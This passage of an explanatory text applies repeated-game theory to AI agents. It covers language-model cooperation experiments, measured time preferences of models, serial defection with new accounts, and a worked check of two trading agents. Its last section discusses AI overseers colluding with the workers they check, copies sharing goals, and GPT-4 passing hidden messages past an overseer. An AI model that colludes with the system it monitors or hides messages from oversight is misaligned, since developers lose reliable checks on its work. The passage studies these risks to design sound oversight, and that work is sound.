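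Theory does not predict that a longer history will reduce cooperation. Players who can remember more can still use any strategy that needs less memory, so the simple cooperative equilibria remain possible. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long history keeps occasional defections and the retaliation that follows in the prompt for many rounds, and the model continues the pattern. To test this, they replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history matters as well as its length.

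The matches may not have ended at random, as the prompt implied they would. With a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round, a match would last 100 rounds on average and reach the experiment's limit of 500 less than 1 percent of the time. Yet the main design has 756 matches, and Liu and colleagues report 378,000 pieces of written reasoning, exactly 500 per match. The comparison between short and long histories still holds, because the stated chance was the same in both.

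The models mentioned the long run less often in their written reasoning as the history grew. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one of the models, Mistral-7B, further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three not covered in training. However, 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Lowering the stated chance of another round could test this, because a model that had learned to weigh the future should then defect.

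## What counts as an AI agent's discount factor, 2024 to 2026

Experimenters can state δ in a prompt, but firms that deploy AI agents rarely do. An analyst who wants to know whether such an agent will cooperate has to get δ from another source, and at least four quantities could serve as δ.

### Four candidates for δ

Suppose the buyer's firm hands its side of the monthly exchange to an AI agent.

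- The training parameter is the weight that the training algorithm put on a reward one step later. A step is usually much shorter than a round. If the parameter was 0.99 and each exchange takes 100 steps of reading messages and comparing offers, a reward one exchange later had a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.
- The chance of continued deployment is the probability that the same agent will handle next month's exchange. If the firm switches to another agent in 45 percent of months, this is 0.55.
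- The firm's own δ combines its patience with the chance that trade continues. With impatience of 5 percent a year and a 90 percent chance of another exchange, it is 0.896.
- The agent's revealed preference is the rate implied by its choices between earlier and later payments. A rate of 5 percent a year gives 0.996 per month.

The seller may play grim trigger or always defect. The table shows how likely grim trigger must be for honesty to pay.

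| Candidate | δ per month | Lowest probability of grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training parameter | 0.37 | Honesty never pays |
| Continued deployment | 0.55 | 69% |
| Firm's own δ | 0.896 | 6% |
| Revealed preference | 0.996 | 0.2% |

If the two strategies are equally likely, two of the candidates predict cheating and two predict honesty.

The right discount factor depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that serves the firm faithfully should use 0.896, because the firm keeps losing business after another agent takes over. An agent that cares only about its own results before the firm replaces it should use 0.55 at most. The training parameter matters less directly, since it affected which habits training rewarded, but a trained agent need not calculate with it. If every training episode contained a single exchange, training gave later exchanges no weight, whatever the parameter was.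 Some algorithms, such as Frick's, have no such parameter.

Revealed preferences are the only direct evidence of how an agent weighs the future, but the usual questions offer guaranteed payments, so they leave out the risk that trade ends. If these questions give a discount factor of 0.996 and the chance of another exchange is 90 percent, the discount factor that includes this risk is their product, 0.896.

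### What models choose when offered money now or later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between $1,000 now and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, for example, a payoff after that delay has a weight of one half. They then compared the exponential curve of the standard discounting model with a hyperbola, which gives a payoff after a delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt).

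GPT-4o's discount weights fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Among larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit worse. However, the main analysis by Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend describes only models with fairly orderly preferences.

The shape of an agent's discount curve can decide whether it cooperates. Suppose two agents both give next month's payoff half the weight of today's, and each month's exchange has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another the next month. One agent discounts at a constant rate and the other along the hyperbola 1/(1 + t), with t in months. Including the risk that trade ends, the weights on all later months add up to 0.82 for the first agent and 1.56 for the second. Cooperation under grim trigger requires a sum of at least 1 here, so the second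 agent cooperates and the first cheats. A question about a one-month delay would not tell them apart.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, summarised each model's choices as a single interest rate. They told 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. Each model's rate is the one that best fits that model's choices, and a reliability score measures the fit, where 1 is perfect. The table shows six of the models, with each rate converted into a monthly δ.

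| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | δ per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.991 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.994 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.997 |

The first and last rows show the highest and lowest rates among the 16 models. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.75, and newer models tended to score higher. A model scores lower if its rate changes with the delay, as with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a higher rate over one month than over longer periods.

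For monthly trade, the differences between models hardly matter. The gap between the most and least patient models is 0.006, so a change of one percentage point in the chance of another exchange has a larger effect on δ. Even if the traders met once a year, a discount rate of 11.4 percent would leave δ at about 0.9, well above both thresholds. If these rates carry over to repeated games, an agent is unlikely to cheat out of impatience.

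Whether they carry over is uncertain, because the models were choosing for a user whose preferences they did not know. When Fish and colleagues added that the user wanted decisions based on a particular interest rate, 15 models chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time, so most can apply a user's discount rate when told what it is. Adding a name for the user did not significantly change the rates of the six models tested this way. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future.

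Smaller models may have no discount factor to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families a smaller payment soon or a larger one up to 180 days later. They estimated how the choice depended on the wait and the premium for waiting. Under any normal form of discounting, a longer wait requires a larger premium. Most of the models did not follow this pattern, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on accepted smaller premiums for longer waits. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but switching its reasoning on or off changed the premiums it required.

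### Time preference inside a model

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a small Qwen model that produce its time preference. The researchers ran the model on prompts with different time horizons, copied the activity of single components from one run into another, and checked whether the model's choice changed. This method and several others pointed to the same group of components in the middle and upper layers.

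The researchers could also shift the preference directly. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer raised the odds that the model favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse. Anyone who can modify a model this way may be able to change its patience without changing the payoffs or the prompt.

On a standard questionnaire, the models tested had discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. But these preferences shifted when models wrote out their reasoning first, which made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

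Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. If the money has to arrive within one to five years, only the first option arrives in time. The Qwen model chose the second about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. A model that ignores a deadline may also ignore how long a partnership will last, even if its answers to ordinary money questions imply a low interest rate.

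### Leaving before the punishment

A threat deters a patient agent only if the agent would still be there to suffer the loss after cheating. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies a large population of players who meet in pairs. Either partner can leave at any time and start again with someone new, who cannot see what happened before. If all the other traders play grim trigger, a cheat can send spoiled goods, leave before the partner retaliates, and do the same to the next partner, earning 5 every month. Berker and Conitzer call such players "serial defectors" and point out that AI agents, such as trading bots, may be able to hide their identity more easily than people can.

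Traders can deter this by making every new partnership start badly. Suppose all new partners cheat each other for n months and are honest after that. A trader who cheats during the honest phase gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in each of the next n months while starting again with a new partner. Honesty is at least as good if

2(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 2

or δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1. One bad month is never enough, because the loss is the same size as the gain and comes later.

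| Bad months at the start | Lowest δ | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not stable |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 0.504 | 2.06 |

With more bad months, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation approaches the usual 1/2, but honest traders earn less. In an ordinary repeated game, a threat that works doesn't reduce anyone's earnings, because nobody has to carry it out. Here every trader goes through the bad months up front, including those who would never cheat.

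Berker and Conitzer call the bad start "hazing". They prove that the best plan in which both players always act alike consists of a hazing period followed by a constant payoff forever. For players with δ close to 1, the plan is stable if, before every round, the payoff a player has already lost to hazing is more than the player could gain by deviating in that round, with both amounts measured against the final payoff. When the players have many actions, finding the plan that loses the least payoff is computationally hard (NP-hard), although their algorithms were fast in practice.

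In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) let the two partners play different roles, and let players leave even when nobody has cheated. The second change rules out some plans that look attractive. Suppose the buyer pays honestly in the first month but receives spoiled goods, and both are honest afterwards. A buyer who cheats later has to go through another first month with a new partner, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 2/3. But the seller earns 5 in the first month and 3 in each later month, so the seller does best by leaving every partner after one month, which never breaks the agreement.

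In some games, though, the most efficient stable plan has to put more of the hazing on one player than on the other, even when the game is symmetric. Fleischmann and colleagues also cite simulations in which most learning agents came to leave partners who had defected, much as the model assumes.

### New versions, copies and accounts

If a record belongs to the agent, a firm can leave a bad record behind by replacing the agent with a new version. If the record belongs to the firm's account, the firm bears the loss, but the old version will consider that loss only if its goal includes what happens after it is replaced. The same problem arises with the clerk who has left the firm by the time the other trader retaliates. A good record can also mislead, since the new version may behave differently from the one that earned it.

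Copies raise the opposite problem, because one record may cover many agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Suppose a firm runs ten copies of an agent, each trading with a different partner, and all ten partners stop cooperating for good if any copy cheats. A single act of cheating gains the firm 2 and costs it 20 in every later month, so it does not pay if

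20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

This holds for any δ of at least 1/11, or about 0.09. But if all ten copies cheat in the same month, the firm gains 20 instead of 2, and the threshold returns to 1/2. A shared record therefore protects well against one copy going wrong but adds no protection if all of them change together, as they might after an update. The threshold is also 1/2 for a copy that counts only its own results.

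A cheat can restart by opening a new account, without any change to the agent. A fee for opening an account can replace hazing. If a cheat has to pay a fee F next month, cheating brings no net gain when δF ≥ 2, so at δ = 0.9 the fee must be at least 2.22. A newcomer loses more than this from two months of hazing, 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. A deposit returned to traders who stay honest would be cheaper still, but someone would have to establish who had cheated. Without a fee, a deposit or a shared record, even very patient agents have little reason to be honest. This may be one reason cooperation between language models fell when Tewolde and colleagues gave them new partners every round, although the models did see some of each new partner's history.

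### Checking one pair of agents

Suppose both trading firms now use AI agents, and an analyst has to judge whether the agents can be relied on to trade honestly.

The analyst first checks the payoffs, because the figures 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the firms' profits and the agents may pursue something else. If the seller's agent earns credit for cutting shipping costs but loses none when the buyer stops ordering, it will cheat at any δ. We assume here that the analyst has checked this and that each agent pursues its firm's monthly profit.

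The two agents have different values of δ. Both firms discount at 5 percent a year, a factor of about 0.996 a month, and the chance of another exchange is 95 percent. The seller's agent counts all its firm's later profits, so its δ is 0.95 × 0.996, or about 0.95. The buyer's agent counts profits only until its firm replaces it, which has a 40 percent chance of happening each month, so its δ is 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.57.

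The analyst can then compare these values with the conditions for cooperation. The third row uses the carrier's reports, which are wrong 10 percent of the time. The fourth applies if agents can open new accounts that nobody can link to their old ones.

| Condition | Lowest δ | Seller's agent (0.95) | Buyer's agent (0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | 0.50 | Met | Met |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.60 | Met | Not met |
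| Grim trigger with noisy reports | 0.59 | Met | Not met |
| New accounts, two bad months at the start | 0.62 | Met | Not met |

Even with perfect monitoring and fixed identities, the buyer's agent should be honest only if it is at least 61 percent sure that the seller's agent plays grim trigger. With noisy reports, it should cheat. An analyst who checked only the equilibrium threshold would miss this and approve both agents.

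The buyer's firm can solve the problem by making its agent count the profits earned by later versions, which raises the agent's δ to 0.95. Both agents then meet every condition. They can cooperate even when reports are noisy and accounts are also unlinked, if partners separate after each bad report and every new partnership starts with two bad months. Each firm would earn about 2.5 a month on average, compared with 3 if everyone could see everything.

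If the conditions hold, honest trade can be an equilibrium, but the agents may have learned a different one. The analyst should therefore also run the agents against each other, vary the chance of another exchange from below the thresholds to above them, and force one agent to cheat to see how the other responds. Ideally, the analyst would test the versions that the firms will use and repeat the tests after every update.

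### Cooperation that outsiders do not want

The same payoffs could describe two agents that set prices for competing shops. Cooperating then means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The thresholds are unchanged, but customers lose whenever the agents meet those thresholds. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat unwanted cooperation, which they call collusion, as one of three ways systems of several agents can fail. The other two are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for them.

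Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as strong evidence of collusion. Many of the stations began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent after both adopted it, and across all markets with competition they rose by 9 percent. This fits the pricing simulations, but it is not possible to tell from margins alone whether the software punished price cuts.

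Several remedies for the traders would make a high price easier to sustain here: counting the profits of later versions, reporting each agent's actions accurately and tying records to a lasting identity. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which agents that cared more about future rewards cooperated more in simulated social dilemmas, where cooperation was desirable. The same patience would help the agents of competing shops collude. An analyst has to decide whose interests count before recommending a higher or lower δ.

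The question also arises when developers use one AI system to check another's work, which depends on the two not cooperating against the developer. Suppose a worker and its overseer both gain if the overseer ignores the worker's mistakes, with the same payoffs as the traders. If the same two meet on almost every task, they are likely enough to meet again that their cooperation can last. But if the developer picks the overseer at random from ten for each task, a given pair has only a 10 percent chance of meeting on the next one, far below the threshold of 1/2.

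Rotation works only if the ten overseers are separate parties that cannot share what they know. If they are copies of one model with a shared memory and goal, the worker in effect always faces the same partner. Keeping their records separate may not be enough, because models can hide information in ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time.

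Copies might also cooperate for a reason unrelated to the future. An agent facing a close copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is better even in a single round. Lowering δ would not prevent this. A developer can test for it by having copies play a single round, where later punishment is impossible. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, but their prompts had told them to maximise their own points.
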